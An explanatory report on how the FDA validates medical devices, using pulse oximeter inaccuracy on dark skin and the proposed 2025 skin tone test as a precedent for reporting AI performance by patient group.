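# Reporting AI performance by skin tone and other patient groups: what medical device validation offers as a precedent

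## How medical devices are validated, and what reporting by group adds

A pulse oximeter is a small sensor, usually worn on a fingertip, that estimates how much oxygen is in a person's arterial blood. Doctors, nurses and people at home rely on it because the alternative is to draw blood from an artery and analyse it. Laboratory studies suggest that some oximeters are less accurate on dark skin, especially when oxygen is low. In response, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, proposed a test in January 2025. Under its draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a manufacturer would check accuracy separately for three bands of skin tone and show that the results do not differ by too much. This is a form of subgroup reporting, which means giving a product's performance for each defined group of people as well as overall.

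A regulator that can make oximeter manufacturers show accuracy by skin tone may be able to require the same of AI developers, since much medical AI is already regulated under the same law. The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them by the same route as oximeters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). But the FDA's authority over AI covers only products that meet the legal definition of a device. That excludes software for hospital administration, wellness apps, some of the software that advises clinicians, and all AI outside medicine.

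### What a validation study consists of

Validating a product means showing in a study that it does what its maker sells it to do. Such a study has five parts: a product, an intended use, a reference measurement, a study population and a performance figure. Nevisense, a device that helps dermatologists decide whether to biopsy a suspicious mole, is one example. The FDA (2022) described the evidence for it in a briefing on skin lesion analyzers for its outside advisers.

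The product is a handpiece that passes a weak current through the skin, with software that turns the electrical response into a score from 0 to 10 and treats scores above 3.5 as positive. Its intended use is to give dermatologists more information when they are deciding whether to biopsy a lesion that shows some sign of melanoma but is not obviously melanoma. The reference measurement, which engineers call the ground truth, was a laboratory examination of each lesion after its removal. The study population was 1,951 patients with 2,416 lesions. The main result covered 1,943 of those lesions, including 265 melanomas, and showed a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 34.4%.

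Those figures hold for that combination. Some commenters asked the FDA to let general practitioners use devices of this kind. The Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) records that the agency refused, partly because of how manufacturers had tested the devices and partly because of the training needed to use them. Experts can also disagree about the reference measurement. The FDA's advisers generally wanted a tissue diagnosis for every lesion, but some would have accepted agreement among experts for certain benign ones. The reference is less open to dispute in oximeter studies, where a laboratory instrument measures the oxygen saturation of an arterial blood sample (SaO2) and the investigators compare the oximeter's estimate (SpO2) with that.

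The study population matters most for subgroup reporting. A performance figure is an average over all participants, so it is weighted towards the groups that supplied most of the cases.

### The basic performance measures

A device that answers yes or no, as Nevisense does once it has applied its cut-off, needs a different pair of measures from a device that gives a number, such as an oximeter.

- Sensitivity is the share of cases with the disease that the device flags. Nevisense flagged about 256 of 265 melanomas, which is 96.6%.
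- Specificity is the share of cases without the disease that the device clears. At 34.4%, Nevisense clears about 34 of every 100 harmless lesions and flags the other 66.
- Bias is the average error, here the mean of SpO2 minus SaO2. Three readings with errors of +3, +1 and −1 percentage points have a bias of +1. (The word carries no judgement about fairness in this use.)
- Arms, short for accuracy root mean square, is the square root of the mean squared error. The same three readings give √((9 + 1 + 1)/3), or about 1.9 points.

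High sensitivity is easy to achieve if specificity can be low. A device that flagged every lesion would have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity. MelaFind, an optical device with much the same purpose as Nevisense, came fairly close to that, with 98.3% sensitivity and 10.6% specificity, although the dermatologists in its study had a specificity of only 5.5%. One commenter told the FDA that sensitivity and specificity should at least add up to more than 1, the total expected from random guessing. The sum is 1.09 for MelaFind and 1.31 for Nevisense. A subgroup report that gives only sensitivity can therefore mislead, because a device could reach equal sensitivity in two groups by flagging far more harmless lesions in one of them.

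Arms has a different weakness, which is that it mixes steady error (bias) with scatter. Its square equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors. An oximeter that always reads 2 points high has an Arms of 2. One that reads 2 points high half the time and 2 points low the rest also has an Arms of 2, but its bias is zero. The steady error is more worrying for a patient, because a reading that is always too high can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen.

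Pooling adds to the problem. Suppose three quarters of the readings in a study come from people with lighter skin, for whom Arms is 2%, and one quarter from people with darker skin, for whom it is 4.5%. The overall figure is √(0.75 × 2² + 0.25 × 4.5²), or about 2.8%. That is within the 3% limit the FDA's draft recommends, but the overall figure alone would not show that one group's error was more than twice the other's.

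### Device classes and routes to market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I holds low-risk products such as examination gloves and elastic bandages. They have to meet only the general controls that apply to every device, which require the manufacturer to register with the FDA, report adverse events and follow rules on manufacturing quality. Most class I products go on sale without FDA review. Class II holds moderate-risk products such as endoscopes and syringes. For these, the FDA adds special controls, which are binding requirements specific to each type of device. Class III holds high-risk products, such as breast implants and dermal fillers, for which the available information does not show that general and special controls would make them acceptably safe.

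A class III device normally needs premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer typically has to prove safety and effectiveness with data from its own product. Most class II devices take a less demanding route, called 510(k) after a section of the statute. The manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A product with no predicate is automatically placed in class III, even if its risks are modest. The FDA can use the De Novo route to put this new type of device in a lower class, usually with special controls, and later products can use it as their predicate.

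Medical oximeters are class II devices and go through 510(k), according to *Pulse Oximeter Regulation in the USA*, an overview by Eydelman, the director of the responsible FDA office. Most AI-enabled devices also go through 510(k). The process is essentially a comparison with an older product, so if results by skin tone were never required for the older product, the comparison itself does not require them for the new one. The requirement has to come from elsewhere, and for class II devices the obvious source is a special control.

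MelaFind and Nevisense, the two skin lesion devices, both came to market through PMA. In March 2026 the FDA moved this type of device from class III to class II, so that future products can use 510(k). In 2022, most members of its advisory panel had thought the agency did not know enough about the devices to write adequate special controls. The FDA disagreed, but it expanded the controls after the meeting. Its additions included a requirement to test across age, body site and skin type.

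### Which documents bind a manufacturer

Whether anyone can enforce a demand for subgroup results depends on the kind of document that contains it. A statute is an act of Congress, such as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which creates the three device classes and gives the FDA its powers over devices. A regulation is a rule that the FDA makes under the statute, and both bind manufacturers. Special controls are normally part of a regulation, so they are also binding, but only for the type of device that the regulation covers. Their wording usually shows that they are binding. For example, the special controls in *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, in the online federal code (eCFR), begin with what design verification and validation "must include".

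Guidance is the FDA's advice on how to satisfy the law. It does not bind the public or the agency, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019), and the FDA may not use words such as "must" or "required" in it except to describe a duty that already exists in a statute or regulation. A manufacturer may take another approach that complies with the law. But FDA staff may depart from guidance only with a justification and a supervisor's agreement, so a manufacturer that follows it has a fair idea of what reviewers will accept.

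A draft guidance has even less weight, since the FDA publishes it for comment and marks it "Not for Implementation". The skin tone test for oximeters is still at this stage. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the FDA had put finishing the oximeter guidance on its second-tier list for fiscal 2027, among documents to publish if resources permit. Guidance on AI-enabled devices is in the top tier. The FDA's 2013 oximeter guidance stands until the new one is finished, so anyone who uses the skin tone test as a precedent is citing a recommendation that is not yet in use.

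Manufacturers must comply with some device standards but not others. Voluntary standards come from outside government. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes one for oximeters, ISO 80601-2-61, which covers accuracy testing, among other things. The FDA recognizes this standard, so a manufacturer can support a submission by declaring that its product conforms, but no law requires it to do so. A voluntary standard becomes binding when a regulation adopts it by reference, as happened for device manufacturers on February 2, 2026, with ISO 13485, on quality management. The FDA can also establish its own performance standard as a special control, as the eCFR's *Purpose and scope* describes.

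### Four demands that sound alike

A regulator that wants a product to work for people with dark skin can ask for four different things, which people often treat as one. It can tell the manufacturer to include the group in the study. It can ask for a separate result for the group, either in the file that goes to the regulator or in the labeling (the instructions and information that accompany the device). It can set a minimum level of performance within the group. Or it can set a non-disparity margin, which is the largest difference in performance between groups that a product can have and still pass the test.

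Suppose a program flags possible skin cancers in photographs. The manufacturer tests it on 400 cancers, and it flags 342 of the 360 in people with lighter skin and 32 of the 40 in people with darker skin. Overall sensitivity is 374 out of 400, or 93.5%, which would meet a general requirement of 90%. The table applies the four demands to the same study, with a minimum of 90% in each group and a margin of 5 percentage points.

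| Demand | What the study shows | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Include the group | 40 cancers in people with darker skin | Yes |
| Report results for it | Sensitivity of 95% on lighter skin and 80% on darker skin | Yes |
| Reach 90% in each group | 80% on darker skin | No |
| Keep the gap within 5 points | A gap of 15 points | No |

The manufacturer has been entirely open, but the program still misses one in five cancers in people with darker skin, compared with one in twenty in everyone else. Reporting may lead hospitals to avoid such a product or use it with more care, but it does not keep the product off the market.

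A program can also meet a minimum without meeting a margin, or the reverse. One with sensitivities of 99% and 91% in two groups meets the 90% minimum in both but exceeds the 5-point margin. One with 84% and 82% stays within the margin but misses the minimum, and it is worse for both groups. A manufacturer could also meet a margin by letting performance slip in the better-served group, which helps no patient. A regulator that cares about both the level of performance and the gap between groups probably has to require both a minimum and a margin.

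Sensitivity is harder to judge in small groups. With 32 cancers flagged out of 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to just under 90%, so the failure is fairly clear. If the study had contained only 10 cancers on darker skin, with 8 flagged, sensitivity would still be 80%, but the interval would run from about 49% to 94%. The program would then fail if the manufacturer had to show that sensitivity is above 90%, but pass if the regulator had to show that it is below 90%. The second rule would reward manufacturers for recruiting fewer patients from the group. In its oximeter draft, the FDA puts the burden on the manufacturer, which should demonstrate each criterion with statistical significance.

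Existing documents adopt different items from the list. The March 2026 regulation on skin lesion devices requires inclusion and reporting. It also requires 90% sensitivity for the most dangerous lesions, but not within each group. The oximeter draft only recommends a margin between skin tone groups, and its 3% limit on Arms covers all participants together. Neither document requires the product to reach a minimum in each skin tone group.

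## What the standard pulse oximeter test missed

The FDA's 2025 draft would replace a test that the agency has recommended since 2013. In the older test, a manufacturer takes readings from ten or more healthy volunteers and pools them into a single accuracy figure. An oximeter can pass this test and still read several points too high on dark skin, partly because of how the sensor works and partly because pooling can obscure errors in one group.

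### From light to a saturation figure

Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs more infrared light when it is carrying oxygen and more red light when it isn't, according to the FDA's *Review of Pulse Oximeters and Factors that can Impact their Accuracy* (2022). An oximeter therefore shines a red and an infrared beam into the finger, usually at wavelengths of 660 and 940 nanometres, and a detector measures how much of each comes out.

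Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, so the device has to isolate the arteries. It does this by their pulse. Each heartbeat pushes a little more blood into the finger, and the light at the detector dips. This pulsing part is only 2% to 5% of the total absorption, according to Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023), in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*. For each beam the device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part, and then it divides the red result by the infrared one:

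R = (red pulsing ÷ red steady) / (infrared pulsing ÷ infrared steady)

A high R means the arterial blood is absorbing a lot of red light and so is short of oxygen. The device converts R to SpO2 with a look-up table. The manufacturer builds this table by measuring R in people whose true saturation it knows from blood samples. If the table follows the line SpO2 = 110 − 25R, a common teaching approximation, an R of 0.6 gives 95% and an R of 1.0 gives 85%.

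Melanin, the pigment that makes skin dark, does not pulse. If it only dimmed each beam by a fixed fraction, the pulsing and steady parts would shrink together and the division would cancel it out. But R also depends on how far the light travels through the tissue. In the derivation that Al-Halawani and colleagues set out,

R = (ε₆₆₀ × l₆₆₀) / (ε₉₄₀ × l₉₄₀)

where ε is how strongly the blood absorbs light of that wavelength and l is the length of the light's path. The table treats the ratio of the two path lengths as the same in everyone. Melanin absorbs light, and dark skin also scatters it differently, so the ratio may not match that of the people on whom the manufacturer built the table.

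Even a small mismatch matters, because the error grows as oxygen saturation falls. If R comes out 5% too low, the straight line above gives a person with a true saturation of 95% a reading of 95.75%, which is harmless. A person at 70% gets a reading of 72%. Laboratory studies have found the same pattern.

The optical explanation is plausible but incomplete. Tobin and Jubran (2022), in *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias*, cite experiments with black nail varnish to support it. But the varnish made oximeters read too low, whereas their usual error on dark skin is to read too high. The experiments show that a pigment can disturb the reading, but not why melanin would raise it.

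### The early evidence

Jubran and Tobin had published one of the first warnings in 1990. They studied 54 patients on ventilators, 29 of them Black and 25 white, at two US institutions, according to *Update on the management of acute respiratory failure*. They compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples while adjusting the oxygen supply. The mean and standard deviation of the error were each about 2 points in white patients and above 3 in Black patients. That corresponds to an Arms of about 2.8 in white patients and more than 4.2 in Black patients. Keeping the reading at 92% ensured a safe level of oxygen in 91.7% of white patients but in only half of the Black patients.

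The two doctors concluded that manufacturers had calibrated their devices largely on white people. They could not check this, because the algorithms are trade secrets. They recommended that manufacturers collect data from Black patients and build better algorithms, and 31 years later they knew of no manufacturer that had tried.

A study of 54 very sick people could not separate the effect of skin colour from other differences between the groups. Laboratory studies came closer. In a desaturation study, healthy volunteers breathe gas with less and less oxygen while investigators draw arterial blood and record the oximeter reading at the same moment. Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus (2005), in *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation*, tested three oximeters this way on 11 people with dark skin and 10 with light skin. At true saturations of 60% to 70%, the devices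 read 3.56 percentage points too high on dark skin and 0.37 points too high on light skin. The errors varied no more on dark skin than on light skin, so the problem was a consistent overestimate.

The shift also depended on the product. The gap between dark and light skin at those saturations was 2.35 points for the Nonin device and 4.30 for the Nellcor. The gap was statistically significant at every saturation for the Nellcor but only below 70% for the Nonin.

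In *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation*, Feiner and colleagues (2007) then tested 36 people with two kinds of sensor from each of three manufacturers. Dark skin again raised the readings at low saturation, more with adhesive sensors than with clips. But changing the sensor could affect readings just as much. Between 70% and 80% saturation, one Masimo monitor read 2.61 points too high on average with a clip and 1.58 points too low with a disposable sensor. A result for dark skin therefore applies to a particular combination of monitor and sensor, and a buyer can learn little from it about other products.

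### Undetected low oxygen in hospitals

In the laboratory studies, errors were largest at saturations below 80%. Decisions about oxygen or hospital admission usually depend on readings in the low 90s, so it was unclear how many patients the error harmed.

In December 2020, Michael Sjoding of the University of Michigan and colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that searched hospital records for occult hypoxemia, meaning an arterial saturation below 88% while the oximeter showed 92% to 96%. Their Michigan data held 10,789 pairs of measurements from 1,333 white and 276 Black adults on supplemental oxygen, according to HealthDay's *Pulse Oximeter Readings May Be Inaccurate in Black Patients* (2021). When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed hypoxemia 11.7% of the time in Black patients and 3.6% of the time in white patients. *The Silent Saboteur*,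 a teaching case for doctors, now includes these figures.

Other hospital records show similar racial differences. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the rates of occult hypoxemia were 9.6% for Black children and 5.8% for white children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found more occult hypoxemia among Black patients than white patients on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals, so the problem also occurred outside intensive care.

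There are several reasons not to read these gaps as a direct measure of what skin colour does to an oximeter:

- The records contain race but hardly ever skin colour. One study of COVID-19 patients, which *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* describes, found that oximeters read 5.8 points too high in Asian patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 2.4 in white patients when true saturation was 85% to 89%. Pigment alone would hardly produce that order.
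- Sjoding's team and most of those who followed pooled devices from different manufacturers, as the same article objects. That can make a fault in some products look like a fault in all of them.
- Nurses and doctors often take the reading and the blood sample some minutes apart, and a patient's oxygen can change in between.
- The groups may differ in how many people truly have low oxygen. If they do, then among patients with a reading of 93%, the sicker group will include more people whose true value is below 88%, even if the oximeter is equally accurate in both.

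The gap between skin tones was also larger in hospitals than laboratory work had led doctors to expect, as the *APSF Statement on Pulse Oximetry and Skin Tone* from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation noted. Poor circulation may explain much of the difference. It weakens the pulse signal at the finger, and it is common in very sick patients but rare in healthy volunteers. *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* (Gudelunas et al., 2023) tested two common hospital oximeters on 146 healthy people, measuring both skin tone and blood flow to the finger. When blood flow was low, the devices missed hypoxemia in 1.1% of cases on light skin, 8.2% on medium skin and 21.1% on dark skin. According to the FDA's draft, the advisers the agency convened in 2022 also thought factors such as poor circulation explained part of the gap.

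If pulse oximeters are least accurate in patients with both dark skin and poor circulation, a test on healthy people with warm hands will understate the error for the patients who most need a correct reading. Recruiting more healthy volunteers with dark skin would not solve this, because they would still have good circulation.

### Delayed treatment

COVID-19 made it possible to study the consequences, because hospitals used fixed oxygen thresholds to decide who should get certain drugs. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 24,504 patients in a US hospital network. Relative to blood samples, oximeters read 0.93 percentage points higher in Black patients than in white patients, after adjustment for age, illness and other factors.

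The researchers could check 8,635 of the patients for a concealed need for treatment, which they defined as an oximeter reading of 94% or more when the blood sample was below 94%. Compared with white patients, Black patients had 46% higher odds of a concealed need, and Hispanic patients had 18% higher odds. Patients with a concealed need got their first drug after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for those whose need was visible. They also had about 2.4 times the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days, but they did not die more often.

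The researchers found no sign that a concealed need harmed one race more than another. The error seems to harm patients of any race, but it affects Black patients more often. The study probably understates the harm because it included only patients who had an arterial blood test, which could reveal the mistake. It left out patients who had reassuring readings and never had the test.

There is less evidence on outcomes than on accuracy. The review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* judged that occult hypoxemia is likely to be more common in Black patients, and that patients who have it fare worse. But it found too few comparable studies to conclude firmly whether the resulting harm differs by race.

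Users of the devices could not have been expected to notice the errors, because without a blood sample they could not tell a reading that was 3 points too high from an accurate one. The FDA reviewed 11,713 adverse event reports on oximeters from 2000 to August 2022 and found 99 that might concern inaccurate readings. Three of those mentioned skin pigmentation.

### Larger studies in 2025 and 2026

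Some earlier clinical studies had found no effect of skin tone. A systematic review, *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, counted nine such results among 18 prospective studies. The largest of the nine had 400 participants, only one of whom was in the group with dark skin.

The British EXAKT study was designed to avoid both that weakness and the reliance on race. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) reports its results for 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units and five fingertip models that the National Health Service had given to COVID-19 patients for use at home. The researchers recruited extra patients with darker skin. They measured everyone's skin colour with an instrument and used the measurements to calculate the individual typology angle (ITA), which is lower for darker skin. They took each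 oximeter reading immediately before the blood sample, which gave them 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements.

At any given true saturation, all five models read higher on dark skin than on light skin, by an average of 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points. The scheme told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower, and even a small shift near such a threshold changes many results. Among measurements with a true saturation of 92% or less, the share that wrongly stayed above 94% ranged across models from 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. Each model's rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high on dark skin as on light skin.

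Arms did not reveal any of this because it showed no consistent pattern across skin tones. All five models tended to read too low when oxygen was high and too high when it was low. Dark skin raised readings at both ends, which reduced the error in patients with plenty of oxygen and increased it in patients with too little. Most of the Arms value also came from random scatter. False alarms were less common on dark skin, and Martin and colleagues reject the view that oximeters simply work worse on it.

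The patients were critically ill, and many may have had poor circulation, so the rates could be lower among people at home. The five models were inexpensive, so the results may not apply to hospital equipment. Still, the study makes it hard to attribute the whole problem to badly timed samples or to the use of race as a crude stand-in for skin tone.

A study from November 2026 extends the concern to sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Clinics often count a breathing disturbance only if the oximeter shows a large enough drop in oxygen. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham used two existing US cohorts to compare this method with measures that do not depend on oxygen. The share of a person's airflow disturbances that also met the usual criterion, a 4%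 drop in oxygen, was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. Scoring by heart rate showed no comparable gap.

An error that grows as oxygen falls could cause this, but a constant error could not, because it would cancel out when the clinic subtracts one reading from another. In the earlier example, where R was 5% too low, a true drop of 4 points would appear as 3.8 and miss the criterion. But this study also compared people by race, and it had no arterial samples to confirm that oximeter error was the cause.

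### What the 2013 test asks for

The FDA's 2013 guidance recommends a desaturation study with at least 10 healthy adults and 200 pairs of readings. The participants should have a range of skin pigmentation, and at least two of them, or 15% of the group if that is more, should be "darkly pigmented". The guidance gives no method for judging who is darkly pigmented. The FDA based the proportion on census figures for race, not on the distribution of skin tones in the population. For ordinary finger sensors, the root-mean-square error (Arms) across all the readings should be below 3%.

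This request to include a group is the first of the four demands that regulators can make. It does not require a separate result for the group or set a limit for that result. The international standard for oximeters has no requirement on skin tone.

In a sample of files the FDA examined, the median study had 12 participants, so two people with dark skin would have been enough. Each participant typically supplied about 24 pairs of readings, but repeated readings from one person tend to be similar, so 48 pairs from two people contain much less information than 48 pairs from 48 people.

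A larger study would not necessarily have caught the problem either. Suppose 85% of the readings in a test come from people with lighter skin and 15% from people with darker skin. Both groups have the same scatter, but the oximeter reads on average 0.5 points too high in the first group and 3 points too high in the second. The square of Arms equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which gives the figures below. The last column assumes that the errors are normally distributed.

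| Readings | Bias | Standard deviation | Arms | Chance that a true 88% reads above 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin (85%) | 0.5 | 2 | √(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.1 | 4% |
| Darker skin (15%) | 3 | 2 | √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6 | 31% |
| All | 0.9 | 2.2 | √(0.85 × 4.25 + 0.15 × 13) ≈ 2.4 | 8% |

The product passes the 3% limit comfortably, even though Arms for the smaller group alone is above the limit and the oximeter would miss dangerously low oxygen nearly eight times as often in that group as in the larger one. With everything else unchanged, the bias on darker skin could rise to about 5.6 points before pooled Arms reached 3%. Even if the test recruited enough people with dark skin to supply half of the readings, pooled Arms would be about 2.9% and the product would still pass.

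Whether an oximeter passes can also depend on who takes part in the test. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) reports a laboratory test of 34 oximeters in groups of at least 24 people, at least a quarter of them with dark skin. Twenty-two models met the 2013 limit, and 11 read higher on dark skin than on light skin. The researchers then simulated different selections of participants and found that 18 of the models could pass or fail depending on the selection. Most of the models did not read higher on dark skin, which is a good reason to test each product rather than assume they all share the fault.

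### Whether manufacturers followed the recommendation

The FDA publishes a summary for many of the devices it clears. For a research letter published in *JAMA* in December 2024, Kadija Ferryman of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues searched 767 oximeter summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. According to the trade magazine Sleep Review, at least one of the terms appeared in 17 of 412 summaries (4.1%) from 1996 to 2012, 12 of 87 (13.8%) from 2013 to 2015, and 67 of 268 (25%) from 2016 to 2024. The magazine concluded that most manufacturers still do not comply with the recommendation.

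These numbers are not quite proof of that, because a manufacturer can follow the recommendation without mentioning it in the summary, which is a short extract from a much longer file. Two years earlier, the FDA had reviewed the complete files for 22 submissions from before the guidance and 22 from after it, all of which included clinical studies. Half of the earlier submissions specified categories of skin pigmentation, compared with 21 of the 22 later ones.

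Some products also had no new study to describe. The FDA drew 50 files at random to find its 22 later ones, and set aside another 22 because they needed no clinical data, for example when a manufacturer had made a limited change to its own device. If the same share applied to the 268 summaries from 2016 onwards, about 118 of them would have had no new study, and the 67 with a search term would make up roughly 45% of the rest. This estimate is rough because the periods differ and the FDA's sample was small.

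The presence of a term does not prove compliance either. A summary that gives the participants' ethnicity would count in Ferryman's search even if nobody had assessed their skin. Many of the summaries that did mention skin described it only as "dark" or "light". Similarly, 15 of the 22 later complete files sorted people into two or three categories, such as light, medium and dark, without using a standard colour scale.

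Although the search is therefore weak evidence of what manufacturers tested, it is good evidence of what they told the public. For three quarters of the recent products, a hospital could not learn from the summary whether anyone with dark skin had taken part in a study. The device's instructions were seldom more helpful. Among the 22 later submissions that the FDA reviewed, the labeling listed darker skin as something that might affect accuracy in six, and warned about nail polish or artificial nails in 17.

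## The FDA's proposed skin tone test, step by step

Under the 2013 test, manufacturers decided who counted as "darkly pigmented", needed as few as two such people, and reported one accuracy figure for all participants. The FDA's January 2025 draft would change all three. Manufacturers would still run a desaturation study on healthy adults, but they would recruit them by skin tone, using a stated method, and would have to show that the readings do not differ too much between groups.

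The draft covers oximeters sold for medical purposes, with or without a prescription. It leaves out those sold for sport or general wellness, which the FDA does not review before they go on sale.

### Recruiting the participants

The FDA recommends testing at least 150 healthy adults. An observer compares each person's forehead with the Monk Skin Tone (MST) scale, a chart of ten colours numbered from lightest to darkest. The manufacturer then sorts people into three groups, MST 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. Each group should hold at least 25% of the participants, and men and women should each make up at least 40% of every group.

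At least half of the darkest group should also have an individual typology angle (ITA) of −50° or lower at the forehead, so that an instrument confirms that their skin is dark. In a study of exactly 150 people, each group would need 38 members, and 19 of the 38 in the darkest group would have to meet the ITA condition. The remaining 36 people could have any skin tone.

Several other recommendations make it harder to pick favourable participants, which matters because the choice of participants alone can determine whether an oximeter passes. The manufacturer should enrol people consecutively from those available, leave out anyone whose readings it used to calibrate the device, and include every enrolled participant in the analysis, even those with some missing or invalid readings.

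### Measuring skin colour

To find a person's ITA, an investigator holds a colour-measuring instrument against the skin. It gives a lightness value, L*, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and a value b*, which is higher for yellower colours. The formula is

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

The FDA lists these values for each colour on the MST chart. Colour 8 has an L* of 30.7 and a b* of 13.3, so the fraction is −19.3/13.3, or about −1.45, and the ITA is about −55°. Colour 5, with an L* of 77.9 and a b* of 23.1, has an ITA of about +50°. Martin and colleagues classed skin as "very light" at 55° or above and "dark" below −30° in their English intensive care study.

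The chart's colours correspond only loosely to the instrument's readings. Colours 1 to 4 all have an ITA above 60°, but only 13 of the 903 patients in the English study reached even 55° on the back of the hand. The three colours of the middle group run from about 50° to −20°, which covers light to brown skin. An observer using the chart therefore chooses the nearest match, and two people in the same MST group can have quite different skin tones.

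Researchers have also used two older measures, Fitzpatrick skin type and self-reported race.

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness | Role in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| MST | An observer's match to one of ten colours | Depends on the observer | Sorts participants into groups for comparison |
| ITA | An instrument's reading of skin colour | Needs equipment and varies across the body | Checks the darkest group and tests for a trend at the sensor |
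| Fitzpatrick type | How skin reacts to sunlight, in six steps | Is only a stand-in for colour | None |
| Self-reported race | The group a person identifies with | Covers a wide range of skin colours | The manufacturer records it, but it does not affect the result |

Fitzpatrick type is unreliable when an observer guesses it from a person's appearance. Leeb and colleagues (2024), in *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, assessed 34 healthy people this way and also measured their ITA. The observers often classed people as dark-skinned when their ITA did not indicate dark skin. If a test sets a quota for dark-skinned participants, this kind of error lets a manufacturer fill it with people of medium skin tone.

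Race is a poor substitute for measured skin colour because skin colour varies so much within groups such as Black and Asian Indian people, as *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* points out. Researchers who work from hospital records often have nothing better, but a manufacturer running its own study can measure skin colour directly.

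MST and ITA make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Matching a forehead to the MST chart is quick and inexpensive, and it produces groups that readers can picture. Measuring ITA with an instrument is more consistent, and it can be done on the skin that the sensor's light passes through. For a fingertip sensor, the FDA recommends measuring the back of the finger just below the nail. Martin and colleagues note that ITA varies across the body, so a forehead measurement alone could mislead.

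Michael Lipnick of the University of California, San Francisco, and his colleagues argued in *JAMA* in March 2025 that the FDA still relies too much on the observer. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* sets out their argument. The FDA cites research showing that different observers tend to agree on MST ratings, but Lipnick's group replies that any subjective scale is open to conscious or unconscious bias. Since only half of the darkest quarter needs a low ITA, a study could qualify even if just 12.5% of its participants had objectively dark skin.

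That is a smaller share than the 15% in the 2013 guidance, although it means 19 people instead of two. The criticism also relies on a −50° threshold for dark skin. More of the group would probably count as dark-skinned under the English study's −30° threshold, but the draft does not guarantee it. Lipnick and colleagues would set ITA limits for all three groups, which would fix this with little extra work because the manufacturer has to measure ITA anyway.

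### Collecting the readings

The study should produce at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter and blood readings, an average of 20 to 24 per person. The number per person is about the same as in the 2013 guidance, so the additional readings come from testing more people.

True saturation should range from 70% to 100%, with at least 30% of the pairs in each of the 70–80%, 80–90% and 90–100% bands. Each MST group should also supply at least 30% of the pairs. If the darkest group has only 38 members, they have to provide 900 pairs, or about 24 each.

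The manufacturer should normally test clip and adhesive sensors separately, unless it has evidence that they perform alike. This fits the earlier laboratory finding that changing the sensor can shift readings as much as skin tone does. For a device intended for children under 12, the FDA recommends testing the children's sensor on adults with a range of skin tones. It also recommends collecting some readings from children, because fit affects accuracy.

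### The three criteria

To pass, an oximeter should meet all of these:

1. Arms across all participants is below 3%.
2. The largest difference in bias between any two MST groups is below 3.5 percentage points at true saturations of 70–85%, and below 1.5 points above 85%.
3. The difference in bias that goes with a 100-point change in ITA at the sensor stays within the same two limits.

The hypothetical oximeter that comfortably passed the 2013 test would fail the second and third criteria, because its 2.5-point gap between skin tones is well over the limit for saturations above 85%.

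For the third criterion, a statistician can fit a straight line through the errors. If the reading rises by 0.012 points for every one-degree fall in ITA, the difference over 100 degrees is 1.2 points. A hundred degrees is slightly more than the gap between the medians for light and dark skin in the English study (46° and −44°). But Martin and colleagues found a curved relationship, so a straight line could understate the error at one end of the ITA range.

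The FDA wants each criterion "shown with statistical significance", which means the whole 95% confidence interval, not just the estimate, has to be within the limit. The table applies this to the 1.5-point limit.

| Estimated gap | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Fail |
| 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Pass |
| 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.9 | Pass |

The first product fails because its interval extends to 1.6. The best estimate of the gap is 1.0, but the study does not rule out a gap larger than the FDA allows. In a significance test, the one-sided p-value is about 0.05, and the FDA requires less than 0.025. The manufacturer could try again with a larger study, but it would need about 2.25 times as many participants to match the width of the second product's interval.

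The second product passes even though its interval excludes zero, so it almost certainly reads higher on dark skin. The FDA's term "non-disparate performance" allows a gap, as long as it is smaller than the limit.

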